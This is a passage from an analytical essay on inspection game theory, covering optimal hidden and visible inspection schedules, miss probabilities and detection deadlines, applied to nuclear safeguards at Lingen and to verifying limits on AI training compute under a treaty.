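| 3 | 5 days | none | no number is enough |

As the run gets shorter, the number of inspections needed rises more than proportionally, because the response time stays the same. If the run became 60 times faster each year, which is the upper estimate, it would take less than three days after one year.

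Smooth yearly rates may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computation, to a single change, the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. It also found far smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. This doesn't establish that an operator with a small hidden cluster would benefit less from new algorithms, because those small runs used only around 10^15 or 10^16 operations, far below any treaty threshold. The uneven pace is the greater worry for an inspector. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of average progress. A similar discovery would cut the 145 days to about 20, perhaps with little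 warning.

Having better chips, or more of them, also shortens the run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a given sum can buy grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. If the operator in the example upgraded its chips at that rate, after two years the run would take nine days instead of 16, less than the time allowed for the response. The total supply is growing faster. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. A treaty can limit this growth more easily than it can limit ideas, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment needed to produce them.

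### Inspection frequency in the text of a treaty

A treaty that fixed the frequency of inspections in its text would soon be out of date. In the example above, monthly visits would be far more frequent than necessary at signature but too infrequent about 14 months later, and amending a treaty can easily take longer than that.

Existing proposals allow for revision, mainly of the thresholds. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the parties to a treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If the gain is threefold each year, the deadline could shrink to a third of its length between two meetings. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows faster changes. The head of its technical body can immediately change the thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the limits on research if waiting would be a security risk. These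 changes lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approves them, and each member has a veto. The frequency of inspections is not listed under this emergency power. The draft also fixes some intervals in its text, such as the 90 days each party has to update its register of chips.

A treaty could instead set the required probability of timely detection and the formula for T. A technical body would then update the number of chips, their speed and the threshold, and use them to derive the inspection schedule. This approach would resemble the IAEA's newer performance targets and share their disadvantage, which is that states would be agreeing to inspections without being able to know how frequent they would be.

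Once a run takes less time than the response, more frequent inspections no longer help, and the treaty has to make the run take longer. One way is to keep lowering the amount of computing power that operators may use without monitoring. If training efficiency triples every year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They therefore propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Barnett also thinks some limits on research will probably be necessary if governments want to restrain AI development for more than a few months.

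## Timing inspections the operator cannot observe

An operator who cannot observe inspections has to choose when to start a violation without knowing whether an inspection has already taken place. Diamond solves this problem for continuous time in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, and the inspector can use the solution to calculate the whole year's schedule from one random number. The solution also applies to visible inspections if the operator must commit to a starting date at the beginning of the year.

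### One inspection at any moment

Suppose the inspector has one error-free interim inspection and can carry it out at any moment of the reference period, from 0 to t0. The violation starts at time s and the inspection takes place at time t. The detection delay is then

- t − s, if the violation starts before the inspection
- t0 − s, if it starts at the same moment or later, because only the full verification is left to find it.

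Avenhaus and Krieger compare the game to a duel with reversed time, in which both players have reason to act early but after the other, so neither benefits from choosing a predictable date. If the operator always started a violation on 1 March, the inspector could come on 2 March and cut the detection delay to a day. The operator would then do better to start on 3 March, the inspector to come on 4 March, and so on, as Rothenstein and Zamir argue. A fixed inspection date also fails, as in the game with three dates.

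The inspector's best probabilities follow from a simple comparison. Suppose an operator that could start on day s considers waiting one more day. Waiting shortens the violation by a day in almost every case. The exception is when the inspection falls on exactly that day, because a violation that starts just after it can continue for the remaining t0 − s days. If q(s) is the probability per day of an inspection on day s, waiting costs one day and brings an expected gain of q(s) × (t0 − s) days. The inspector makes the two equal, so that the operator has nothing to gain by choosing one date over another:

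q(s) × (t0 − s) = 1, and therefore q(s) = 1 / (t0 − s).

The formal derivation gives the same result. If Q(s) is the probability that the inspection has taken place by time s, and t* is the last moment at which the inspector may come, the expected delay for a start at s is

D(s) = (t0 − s) × Q(s) + ∫ (t − s) q(t) dt, with the integral running from s to t*.

The derivative of D(s) is q(s) × (t0 − s) − 1, and it has to be zero wherever the operator is indifferent.

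In a year of 365 days, the probability of an inspection is 1/365 on the first day, 1/265 on day 100 and 1/165 on day 200. It rises because an operator that starts just after the inspection gains less and less time as the year goes on. These probabilities add up to 1 at the cut-off,

t* = t0 × (1 − 1/e),

where e is about 2.718. The cut-off is about 63 percent of the way through the period, on day 231, or 19 August. An operator that starts at the cut-off has no interim inspection left to fear and continues until the full verification, t0/e or about 134 days later. Since every earlier start gives the same expected delay, t0/e is also the value of the game. A fixed inspection in the middle of the year would allow 182 days.

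To use the solution, the inspector draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and inspects at time t0 × (1 − e^−u). If u is 0.5, the inspection falls on day 144.

The operator can choose its probabilities by the same reasoning. If the inspector postpones the inspection by a day, the delay grows by a day when the violation has already begun. But the postponement saves t0 − t days if the violation begins on that very day, because the inspection then catches it. The operator makes these effects equal by having started by time t with probability

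P(t) = t0 / (e × (t0 − t)).

At t = 0 the formula gives 1/e, so the operator starts at once with a probability of 37 percent and otherwise at a random time before the cut-off. Without this chance of an immediate start, the inspector would have no reason to inspect in the first days of the year, and the operator could exploit the gap. The formula shows that an operator can secure an average of 134 days before detection against any inspection plan, so no plan can guarantee the inspector a shorter average. It does not predict how a state would behave.

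The operator gains nothing from knowing that there is no interim inspection in the last four and a half months of the year. If it starts a violation on 1 October, it has at most 92 days before the full verification, fewer than the 134 it could expect from an earlier start. An inspection in this period would also come too late against an operator that plays well, because the violation has certainly begun by then and every day the inspector waits beyond the cut-off adds a full day to the delay.

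### Several inspections from one random number

With several hidden inspections, an operator that starts a violation just after one gains only the time until the next. The inspector therefore sets the probability per day of an inspection on a given date to 1 divided by the number of days until the following inspection.

Diamond turned this rule into a series of functions h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, one for each inspection, counted backwards from the end of the year. They satisfy

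hₙ′(x) = hₙ(x) − hₙ₋₁(x), with h₀(x) = 0, h₁(0) = 1 and hₙ(0) = hₙ₋₁(1).

The inspector draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and carries out inspection n, the one with n − 1 interim inspections still to follow, at

tₙ = t0 × (1 − hₙ(1 − u) / hₖ(1)).

Here hₙ(1 − u) is proportional to the time left until the full verification, and hₙ − hₙ₋₁ to the gap before the next inspection. The last condition on the functions makes the latest possible date of one inspection the earliest possible date of the next, so each inspection has its own part of the year. The first three functions are

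- h₁(x) = e^x
- h₂(x) = e^x × (e − x)
- h₃(x) = e^x × (e² − e − ex + x²/2).

The expected delay is t0 / hₖ(1), which is 0.214 t0 for two inspections and 0.150 t0 for three. As with one inspection, the last possible date precedes the full verification by exactly this delay. For larger k, Avenhaus and Krieger give Diamond's approximation t0 / (2k + 2/3), which is already within a tenth of a percent at k = 2 and whose error shrinks exponentially as k grows.

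With k = 2 and a year of 365 days, the first inspection falls between day 0 and day 153 and the second between day 153 and day 287. The table shows the dates for three draws.

| Random number u | First inspection | Second inspection | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | day 16 | day 173 | 157 |
| 0.5 | day 79 | day 236 | 157 |
| 0.9 | day 139 | day 279 | 140 |

The expected delay before detection is about 78 days for a violation that starts on any day up to day 287, and shorter for later starts. If the operator starts on 1 January, the first inspection finds the violation, on average on day 78. If it starts on day 100, there is a 63 percent chance that the first inspection has already taken place, in which case the second finds the violation after 53 to 152 days. Otherwise the first finds it within 53 days. The average delay across these two cases is also 78 days.

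The inspector has to use a single random number to set both dates so that the gap between them stays stable. A low draw makes both inspections early and a high draw makes both late. If the inspector instead drew the two dates independently, each with the same probabilities as before, a late second inspection could follow an early first one. An operator that started a violation around day 73 could then expect 95 days before detection. Using one draw for both dates shortens the expected time to detection by up to 17 days without any extra inspections.

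When k is large, the schedule is close to a regular calendar with a random starting point. The gaps are nearly equal, and each inspection is about equally likely to fall anywhere in its own part of the year. A violation therefore begins, on average, halfway between two inspections, so the expected delay is close to half the gap, which is why the approximation contains 2k. With 11 hidden inspections a year, the expected delay is about 16 days, whereas monthly inspections on known dates allow a delay of 30 days.

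Twenty-six hidden inspections a year would be enough for an expected delay of one week, but they would find some violations sooner than that and others later. Finding every violation within a week requires 52 inspections a year on known dates, one every seven days.

The formulas above count every day of delay equally. If the harm accelerates, a violation that goes undetected for 100 days may be much more than twice as bad as one that goes undetected for 50. Diamond also gave a computational method for such cases, and the best schedules still depend on a single random number.

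### Inspections that miss violations

An inspection that may miss a violation deters an early start less, because an operator that has already begun may escape detection anyway. Starting just after the inspection therefore brings a smaller advantage, and in the game with one inspection the inspector's probability per day becomes

q(s) = 1 / ((1 − β) × (t0 − s)).

The last possible inspection date is now earlier, at t0 × (1 − e^−(1−β)), and the expected delay rises to t0 × e^−(1−β). With β = 0.2, the last possible date moves from day 231 to day 201, and the expected delay rises from 134 days to 164. A less reliable inspection should come earlier in the year because a violation that it misses continues until the full verification.

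For two inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, proved that the expected delay is

t0 / (e^(1−β) × (e^(1−β) − (1 − β)²)).

For larger k the solution is still a conjecture in their 2020 monograph. It keeps Diamond's formula for the dates and changes only the equation for the functions:

hₙ′ = (1 − β) hₙ − (1 − β)² × (hₙ₋₁ + β hₙ₋₂ + β² hₙ₋₃ + …), ending with the term in h₁.

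Avenhaus and Krieger report strong evidence for the conjecture. They found that the necessary conditions for an optimum hold, but did not extend the hardest part of Diamond's proof to inspections that can miss a violation. No general proof appears to have followed.

Substituting the new functions into the expected delay shows that it equals t0 / hₖ(1) for every start up to the cut-off and is smaller for later starts. An inspector who uses the schedule is therefore guaranteed an expected delay of at most t0 / hₖ(1), whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns only whether another schedule could guarantee a smaller one.

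The next table shows the guaranteed expected delay in days for a year of 365 days.

| Hidden inspections | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 164 | 221 |
| 2 | 78 | 103 | 158 |
| 3 | 55 | 75 | 123 |

Two inspections that each miss about 39 percent of violations are as good as a single reliable one. If each misses half, they are worse. An agency therefore has to choose between spending its time on more inspections and on more thorough ones.

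Avenhaus and Krieger compared one large inspection with several smaller ones for a store of used reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. The fuel sits in sealed casks, and inspectors check a random sample of the seals. If the operator has opened one cask out of 100, inspectors who check 84 seals will miss it with probability 0.16. Inspectors can come only at the end of a quarter, and the goal is an expected detection delay of six months. One inspection of 84 seals meets this goal, as do two inspections of 50 seals each (100 in total) or three of 46 (138 in total). The single inspection therefore requires the least work and travel.

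The advantage of a single inspection depends on how much inspectors can do in a day. At Lingen, checking one seal takes about five minutes, and a day's visit leaves only two to three hours inside the store. Even at three hours a day, a single inspection of 84 seals would take three days. That is still less than the total of four days for two inspections of 50 seals each, or six days for three inspections of 46 each. The single inspection would lose this advantage if an agency could send inspectors only for one day at a time.

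*A Generalization of Diamond’s Inspection Model* (Krieger, 2011) adds false alarms to the model, alongside the possibility of missed violations. False alarms matter more for deterrence than for the choice of inspection dates.

### Conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee depends first on the inspector keeping the random number secret. The inspector can publish the method, since the calculation already assumes that the operator knows it. Suppose the operator notices the first of two inspections on day 79. It can work out that the draw was 0.5 and that the next inspection will come on day 236, so it can start a violation at once and have 157 days before detection. Averaged over all draws, an operator that starts right after the first inspection has 153 days, almost twice the 78 days under the hidden schedule. Two evenly spaced inspections on published dates would allow at most 122 days. Diamond's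 schedule is therefore worse than this fixed schedule if the operator is likely to notice inspections.

Avenhaus and Krieger also assume that the operator starts at most one violation in the reference period, and that the violation remains detectable until an inspection finds it. The second assumption fits a broken seal on a cask well but fits a discharge into a river badly, because the operator can close the valve after a week and the water may be clean when the inspector arrives. If the operator can stop and start again, the detection delay no longer measures the harm, and several short violations may go undetected.

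The assumption that the operator knows k is less of a restriction. The schedule gives the same expected delay whenever the violation starts, up to the cut-off, so not knowing k cannot help the operator. It might even help the inspector. Avenhaus and Krieger separately analyse a game in which the operator knows only the expected number of inspections.

The most doubtful condition is that the final check never fails. Suppose there is one error-free interim inspection each year, and the full verification at the end of the year misses a violation with probability 0.1. A missed violation continues until the next year's interim inspection, an average of 134 days later. An operator that starts just after day 231 can then expect to go undetected for 134 + 0.1 × 134, or about 148 days. Starting on 1 January still gives an average of only 134 days, because the interim inspection always finds the violation.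 The operator therefore does best by starting late in the year, when no interim inspection will follow. At the large reprocessing plants where a yearly inventory can overlook a significant quantity of plutonium, the inspector could not safely leave those months without an inspection.

### Working days and fixed dates

Inspection times that fall in the middle of the night are a problem when someone must be at the site, though remote checks largely avoid it. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest moving each inspection to the nearest feasible date. But Krieger warns that an inspector limited to a finite set of dates always has to solve the discrete-time game, because the best probabilities in that game differ from those in the continuous-time game.

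In the discrete solution for one inspection with N possible dates, the inspector gives the first date a probability of 1/N, the second 1/(N − 1), the third 1/(N − 2) and so on, until the probabilities add up to 1. The last date used receives whatever remains. With three dates, this rule gives the probabilities used in the die roll for March, June and September.

Suppose the inspector can come at the end of any month from January to November. The inspector comes with probability 1/11 in January, 1/10 in February, 1/9 in March, 1/8 in April, 1/7 in May, 1/6 in June and 1/5 in July, with the remaining 6 percent for August. The guaranteed expected delay is 4.75 months, compared with 4.41 months in continuous time.

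If the inspector instead draws a date from the continuous solution and moves it to the nearest month-end, the operator can secure about 4.92 months by starting after an inspection date in the first half of the year. Krieger is therefore right that rounding is not optimal, but in this case it gives the operator only about five extra days. Krieger also proved that the best guarantee, as a share of the reference period, never gets worse when the inspector has one more equally spaced date to choose from. An agency that can inspect on any working day loses almost nothing by using the simpler continuous formula.

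The difference is greater when there are few dates and the inspector has more than one inspection. At Lingen, inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, visit every quarter, and Avenhaus and Krieger examined how the IAEA could join one or two of these visits without announcing which. The operator sees these visits, so Diamond's approach fits only if the operator has to choose in advance when to start a violation. On that assumption, two error-free inspections guarantee an expected delay of four months if held on the quarterly dates, and about 2.6 months if they can be held at any time.

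The second figure attracted interest because it is below three months, the conversion time the study used for used fuel. With quarterly dates, the delay is at least three months, because a violation begins right after one inspection and the next is a full quarter away. But the second figure is an average, and if the violation starts on 1 January, the continuous schedule takes more than three months to detect it in about 42 percent of cases.

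Avenhaus and Krieger did not recommend the continuous schedule for Lingen, even though it shortened the delay, because the IAEA would visit on different days from Euratom and the operator would have to receive inspectors more often. At a fuel factory in the same town, they assumed that Euratom came every two months, which gave the IAEA five possible dates. With two error-free inspections, the expected delay was about 3.5 months on those dates and again 2.6 months in continuous time. They used a computer program to find the discrete solution and described the inspector's probabilities as too complicated to give much insight. Diamond's schedule needs only one random number and a short formula, so an agency with many possible dates has good reason to use it and round the results.

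## Timing inspections the operator can observe

An operator that sees each visit can start a violation the day the inspectors leave and continue until they return. It decides on 1 January, and again after each visit, whether to start or wait, instead of choosing one date for the whole year. Game theorists call this sequential planning. Avenhaus and Krieger show that in continuous time the inspector's best strategy is a fixed schedule of regular visits, which the inspector can publish without any disadvantage.

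### Why even spacing is best

Suppose the inspector makes one error-free visit, on day t of a 365-day year that ends with a full verification. An operator that starts a violation on 1 January has t days before detection, and one that starts right after the visit has 365 − t days. Waiting longer in either case only shortens the violation. The operator will choose whichever start gives more time, so the inspector minimizes the delay by making the operator indifferent between them, with t = 365 − t. This puts the visit in the middle of the year and makes the delay 182.5 days.

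With k visits the year has k + 1 gaps, and a violation that starts at the beginning of a gap lasts until its end. If one gap is longer than the others, the operator can use it. Equal gaps remove that option, and the delay is then

t0 / (k + 1).

No other plan can guarantee a shorter average delay before detection, because the operator can respond to any plan by picking one of the k + 1 gaps at random, with equal chances, and starting the violation when that gap begins. With two visits, it starts on 1 January with probability 1/3. If it has not started by the first visit, it starts right after that visit with probability 1/2, and otherwise right after the second. The operator does not need to know the visit dates in advance. The gaps always add up to t0, so their average is t0 / (k + 1) wherever the inspector puts the visits.

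As in discrete time, the inspector gains nothing by deciding step by step. After the first of two visits, on day 122, 243 days remain. The best date for the second visit is the middle of that period, day 243, which is the date already planned. In a 2011 paper, Avenhaus and Krieger found that planning in advance and deciding step by step also lead to the same dates when visits can miss violations or raise false alarms.

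### Why random dates bring no gain

Randomizing the inspection dates cannot reduce the expected delay, because the operator's reply works just as well against random dates. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, it also does not increase the expected delay, as long as the visits stay in order and each visit's average date matches its date in the regular calendar. But they assume that the operator starts a violation only on 1 January or right after a visit, which can mislead when the dates are random, though not when they are fixed.

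Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to decide whether to visit at the end of March or the end of September. The average date is the end of June, and the operator can expect six months before detection whether it starts a violation on 1 January or waits until after the visit. It can do better by waiting to see whether the inspectors come in March. If they do, it starts after they leave and has nine months. If they don't, it starts then and has six months until September. The average is 7.5 months, so tossing the coin has made the inspector's position worse.

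An inspector who wants random dates can avoid this by choosing each one independently, with every day of the year equally likely. The expected delay is then at most t0 / (k + 1), however the operator uses what it has observed. Individual delays still vary much more than under a regular calendar. With 11 visits on random dates, a violation that starts on 1 January has a 14 percent chance of going undetected for more than 60 days, whereas evenly spaced visits would always detect it within about 30.

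Practitioners often like random inspections because they seem to keep a potential violator permanently uncertain. Avenhaus and Krieger cite a 2001 paper by Sanborn, who weighed this appeal against the difficulty of organizing such inspections and the burden on operators. In these models, the uncertainty ends with the last visit of the year, because the operator knows k and can tell that a violation would then go undetected until the full verification.

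The inspector could hold a lottery every day with a 1 in 365 chance of a visit, so that the operator could learn nothing about future visits from past ones. But there would be no visit in 37 percent of years, and a violation that started on 1 January would last 231 days on average instead of 183. With an average of 11 visits a year, the difference is much smaller, about 33 days instead of 30.

### What secrecy is worth

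The table compares the expected delay for visible visits on a regular calendar with the delay for hidden inspections on Diamond's schedule, assuming a 365-day year and no errors.

| Inspections per year | Visible | Hidden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days | 26% |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days | 36% |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days | 40% |
| 11 | 30 days | 16 days | 47% |

The value of secrecy is the reduction in detection delay, which is almost half when there are many inspections. An operator that sees the inspections can start a violation right after one and always have the whole gap before the next, instead of about half of it.

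An agency can replace each hidden inspection with two visible ones and slightly shorten the detection time. Diamond's approximation of that time is t0 / (2k + 2/3) for k hidden inspections, while 2k visible ones give t0 / (2k + 1). Visible inspections are the better use of money if keeping an inspection hidden costs more than a second visit.

The advantage disappears if the operator is likely to notice the inspections. A single hidden inspection does no better than a published one if the operator has a one-half chance of noticing it. An operator that notices the inspection has an average of 231 days until the full verification, and one that does not can still have 134 days before detection. At even odds, these average 182.5 days, the same as for a published visit. The regular calendar's guarantee holds whatever the operator can see.

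### Visits that miss violations

Like a hidden inspection, a visit that can miss a violation should come earlier in the year. With one visit at time t and a miss probability of β, the operator can expect a delay of

- (1 − β) × t + β × t0, if it starts at the beginning of the year
- t0 − t, if it waits for the visit, because the full verification never misses.

Setting these equal gives the best date and the expected delay:

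t = t0 × (1 − β) / (2 − β), and delay = t0 − t = t0 / (2 − β).

With β = 0.3, the inspector moves the visit from the middle of the year to day 150, or 30 May, and the expected delay is 365 / 1.7, or about 215 days. A violation that starts on 1 January, for example, lasts 150 days with probability 0.7 and 365 days with probability 0.3, which averages about 215 days. If the inspector kept the visit in the middle of the year, the operator could start on 1 January and expect the violation to last about 237 days.

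A single hidden inspection with the same miss probability gives a delay of 181 days, almost exactly the delay for a visible inspection that never fails, so secrecy can make up for missing three violations in ten. Secrecy helps less when inspections are very unreliable, because the inspectors would probably find nothing anyway. With β = 0.5, it shortens the delay by only 9 percent, from 243 days to 221.

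For several visits, the calculation uses the fact that a violation the inspectors have just missed has the same prospects as one that starts as they leave. Let D be the expected delay, which the inspector wants to be the same for every start, and g the gap before the next visit. The violation lasts at least g, and with probability β it then continues for another D. So D = g + βD, which means g = (1 − β) × D. The last gap ends with the full verification, so it has to equal D itself. The k shorter gaps and the last one add up to t0, and therefore

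D = t0 / (1 + k × (1 − β)).

The visits are still equally spaced, but each comes earlier, which leaves a longer gap at the end of the year. With three visits and β = 0.3, they fall on days 82, 165 and 247, and the expected delay is 118 days. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that this kind of schedule is optimal for any number of visits.

In the formula, the delay depends only on k × (1 − β), so two visits that each find half of all violations give the same delay as one visit that finds them all. If the operator needs to break only one seal out of 100, the chance of finding it is proportional to the number of seals checked, so the inspector can divide the checks between visits in any way without changing the expected delay. In their 2010 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that checking 78 seals in one visit gives the same expected delay, 6.75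 months, as checking 39 seals in each of two visits, though the single visit saves a journey.

More frequent visits reduce the total number of checks when the operator has to falsify several items, because a small sample is then likely to include at least one of them. In an example from the monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger, the operator must falsify three items out of 100 and the target is an expected delay of 2.9 months. Four visits require 40 checks each, or 160 in total, while seven visits require only 18 each, or 126 in total. Three visits could not meet the target even with perfect inspections. Five visits, with 140 checks in total, are cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit is between 8 and 20 times the cost of one check. If a check takes five minutes, 20 checks take 100 minutes. Most inspectors need longer than that to travel to a site, so four visits would usually be best.

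### A fuel store and a fuel factory

The study for the Joint Research Centre compares hidden and visible inspections at the fuel store and the fuel factory in Lingen. In both cases, one or two IAEA visits a year either coincide with Euratom's regular visits or can take place on any day.

A sealed cask at the store holds 19 fuel elements with about 5 kg of plutonium each, or almost 12 significant quantities in all. The study therefore assumes that a state would open only one cask, which is the hardest case for inspectors who check a sample of seals. The factory may process up to 650 tonnes of uranium a year as gas, powder and pellets. Inspectors visiting the factory can find that the measurements disagree with the operator's reports, but only the yearly material balance can establish that uranium is missing. The delays calculated for the factory therefore end at the first suspicion, and confirmation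 could take until the end of the year.

The table gives the expected delays in months for error-free inspections. "Hidden" here means the operator has to choose its starting date in advance.

| Possible inspection dates | One, hidden | One, visible | Two, hidden | Two, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months (store) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Every two months (factory) | 5.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
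| Any day | 4.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Keeping inspection dates secret helps little when the inspector has few dates to choose from. At the store, with two inspections on quarterly dates, it does not help at all. An agency that joins another agency's fixed visits gives up most of the benefit of surprise, even if it does not reveal which visits it will join.

When the operator can observe visits, restricting the dates does not increase the expected delay in these examples, but it can change the schedule. The best time for a single visit is the end of June, which is a possible date at both facilities. The best times for two visits are the end of April and the end of August. Euratom is at the factory on both dates, so the IAEA can simply announce them. At the store, the IAEA would have to choose one of the three possible pairs of quarterly dates at random, with equal chances. The average delay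 would still be four months, although some violations would go undetected for six.

None of the visible schedules brings the expected delay at the store below the study's conversion time of three months. That would take at least four perfect visits a year. Real visits would leave longer delays because inspectors can check only 24 seals in two hours, so the probability β that they miss one broken seal among 100 is 0.76. (The study gives β as 0.24 here, but that is the probability of finding the seal.) One visible visit then leaves an expected delay of almost ten months, and two leave about eight. The number of seals inspectors can check therefore matters more here than the choice of dates.

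If the authorities cannot agree on which model applies, Avenhaus and Krieger recommend assuming that the operator sees the visits and that the inspector can come on any day. This is the cautious choice because it gives the longest expected delay. It also allows the inspector to announce the dates, and they acknowledge that this recommendation is surprising in a study of unannounced inspections. Separate visits by the two agencies would still be a burden.

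### What an unannounced visit hides

The operator doesn't know the date of an unannounced visit in advance but usually sees the inspectors arrive, so most unannounced visits count as visible in the timing models. At the Lingen store, for example, inspectors need a lifting platform to reach metal seals on top of casks about 6 m high, so the staff can hardly fail to notice the inspection.

Giving no notice can still help, because it leaves the operator no time to conceal a violation. In the formulas, this lowers β but doesn't change the operator's ability to react. If a few days' notice raised β from 0 to 0.3, for example, the expected delay with one visit would rise from 183 days to 215. Avenhaus and Krieger did not model the difference between short notice and none, because they would have had to guess what an operator could hide in the time available.

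With camera surveillance, an inspection at short notice can be almost as effective as an unannounced one. At the time of the study, the IAEA proposed to give German fuel stores 24 hours' notice of a random inspection. Cameras would record the period between the notice and the inspectors' arrival, and the inspectors would then check the recordings for undeclared activity.

The proposal also kept the choice of stores secret, giving each store a 20 percent chance of one interim inspection a year. This resembles inspecting every store each year but missing 80 percent of violations. Even with perfect checks and the best date, the expected delay is 365 / 1.2 days, or about ten months. The state can also know more than the operator of a single store about whether inspectors will still come. Germany had 16 such stores and was to have four interim inspections a year among them. An operator that has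 seen no inspectors by October may still expect them, but after four visits the state knows that no more will come before the yearly verifications.

Remote checks come closest to the hidden inspections in the models. Inspectors can read some electronic seals from outside the storage hall, and some cameras transmit their images. If the data leave the site automatically, the operator cannot tell when anyone examines them. Remote checks also avoid the radiation exposure that limits visits to the store, and could cover many more than 24 seals at a time.

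## Timing inspections against a fixed deadline

When only detection before a deadline counts, the inspector has to maximize the chance that an inspection falls within the critical time after a violation starts. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) solved a model of this problem in which both players plan the whole year in advance. Without false alarms, the best plan gives every part of the year the same chance of an inspection.

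### Periods as long as the deadline

The model divides the reference period into L periods, each as long as the critical time, so a year with a critical time of one month has 12. The inspector carries out k inspections, fewer than L, each at the end of a different period. The operator starts its violation at the beginning of a period. An inspection at the end of that same period detects it in time with probability 1 − β, and any later inspection comes too late. The model does not include full verifications, but one at the end of the year would act as an extra inspection on a known date.

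The inspector does no worse by placing all inspections at the ends of periods. If the operator starts a violation in the middle of a month, exactly one month-end still falls within the deadline. Inspecting mid-month would not improve the inspector's chances either, because the operator can choose one of the 12 months at random and each inspection falls in only one of them.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. With a deadline of six months, the table gives the probability of timely detection.

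| Start of violation | Inspection at end of June | Inspection at end of December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 − β | 0 |
| 1 July | 0 | 1 − β |

If the inspector comes in June with probability q, it detects a January start in time with probability q × (1 − β) and a July start with probability (1 − q) × (1 − β). The operator will choose the start date with the lower detection probability, so the inspector makes the two equal by setting q = 1/2. The probability of timely detection is then (1 − β)/2, or 40 percent if β = 0.2. The operator can prevent the inspector from raising this probability by choosing January or July with equal probability.

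The same reasoning works for any number of periods. The inspection probabilities of the L periods add up to k, so equal chances mean k/L for each, and the timely detection probability is

(1 − β) × k / L.

As with visible visits and expected delay, the number and reliability of inspections matter only through the product k × (1 − β).

An operator that cannot observe inspections cares only about the chance of one in each period, so the inspector can choose among schedules that give the same chances. With four periods and two inspections, the inspector could toss a coin and inspect either in periods 1 and 3 or in periods 2 and 4. Each period then has a 50 percent chance of inspection. But an operator that can observe inspections knows the rest of the schedule after period 1, and can then start a violation in a period without an inspection.

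The inspector can prevent this by choosing each of the six possible pairs of periods with equal probability. If a visit takes place in period 1, the chance of a visit in period 2 falls to 1/3; otherwise it rises to 2/3. These chances average 1/2, so an operator that has to violate at some point gains nothing by waiting. Thomas and Nisgav (1976) found this solution for smugglers who must cross a strait on one of L nights while customs can patrol on only k of them. Their example of contraband was intelligence information, which loses its value if it arrives late.

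Baston and Bostock (1991) added a second patrol boat to the game between customs and a smuggler. If the boats search independently, their chance of catching the smuggler on the same night is less than the sum of their separate chances, so customs should send them out on different nights as long as there are enough nights. Two agencies that inspect the same facility before a deadline face a similar choice. Joint visits waste some of the agencies' effort unless the two teams find more together than the sum of what each would find alone.

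False alarms let the inspector shift some inspections towards the start of the year, because an operator that waits to start a violation risks false accusations in the meantime, which makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the operator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one and loses 0.5 from a false alarm. With α = 0.05, no misses and three inspections in 12 months, the chance of an inspection falls from 27 percent in January to 23 percent in December.

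This result depends on the assumption that false alarms no longer harm the operator once it has started its violation. If they still do, the operator faces almost the same risk of false alarms whenever it starts, and equal chances are optimal again. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus solved the game with both kinds of error for players that plan in advance, but found only special solutions for players that decide step by step.

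### When the two objectives conflict

Suppose an inspector makes three visible visits a year and must detect a violation within one month. To minimize the expected delay, the inspector would visit at the end of March, June and September. But an operator that starts a violation right after a visit has three months before the next inspection, so the probability of timely detection is zero. Drawing three of the 12 month-ends at random raises that probability to 25 percent. If a full verification on 31 December already covers the last month, the inspector can draw from the other 11 month-ends and raise it to 27 percent.

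When inspection dates are drawn at random from 11 month-ends, the expected delay is still three months, even if the operator watches the visits before choosing when to start a violation. But individual delays vary much more. A violation that starts on 1 January has a 34 percent chance of lasting longer than three months and could last nine, whereas the maximum under the regular calendar is three.

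The next table shows the probability of timely detection that each schedule guarantees for different deadlines. The values hold if visits are error-free, a full verification takes place at the end of the year, and detection exactly at the deadline counts as timely.

| Deadline | Regular calendar | Three random month-ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 27% |
| 2 months | 0% | 49% |
| 3 months | 100% | 66% |
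| 4 months | 100% | 79% |

A regular calendar is ideal if the inspector can make enough visits to meet the deadline every time, and useless if there are even slightly too few. With ten evenly spaced visits a year, the gaps are 33 days long, so an operator can always avoid detection within a one-month deadline. Ten visits at random month-ends would detect the violation in time 91 percent of the time. An eleventh visit would raise this to 100 percent and make the random draw unnecessary.

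The IAEA's monthly inspections are too far apart to ensure timely detection for plutonium metal, which a state could convert in as little as seven days. Eleven visits in randomly chosen weeks would still detect a diversion within seven days, but only about 22 percent of the time.

With visible visits, an inspector that cares about both objectives can use the random draw and accept the wider spread of delays. With hidden inspections, the inspector has to choose between a shorter expected delay and a better chance of meeting the deadline. Diamond's schedule for three hidden inspections guarantees an expected delay of 55 days, but its last inspection comes no later than 6 November. An operator that starts a violation after that date has up to 55 days until the full verification, so the schedule can't guarantee any chance of detection within a one-month deadline. Drawing three month-ends at random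 guarantees a 27 percent chance of timely detection, but a violation that starts on 1 January then lasts 91 days on average, 36 days longer than the expected delay under Diamond's schedule.

### An operator that can still decide to comply

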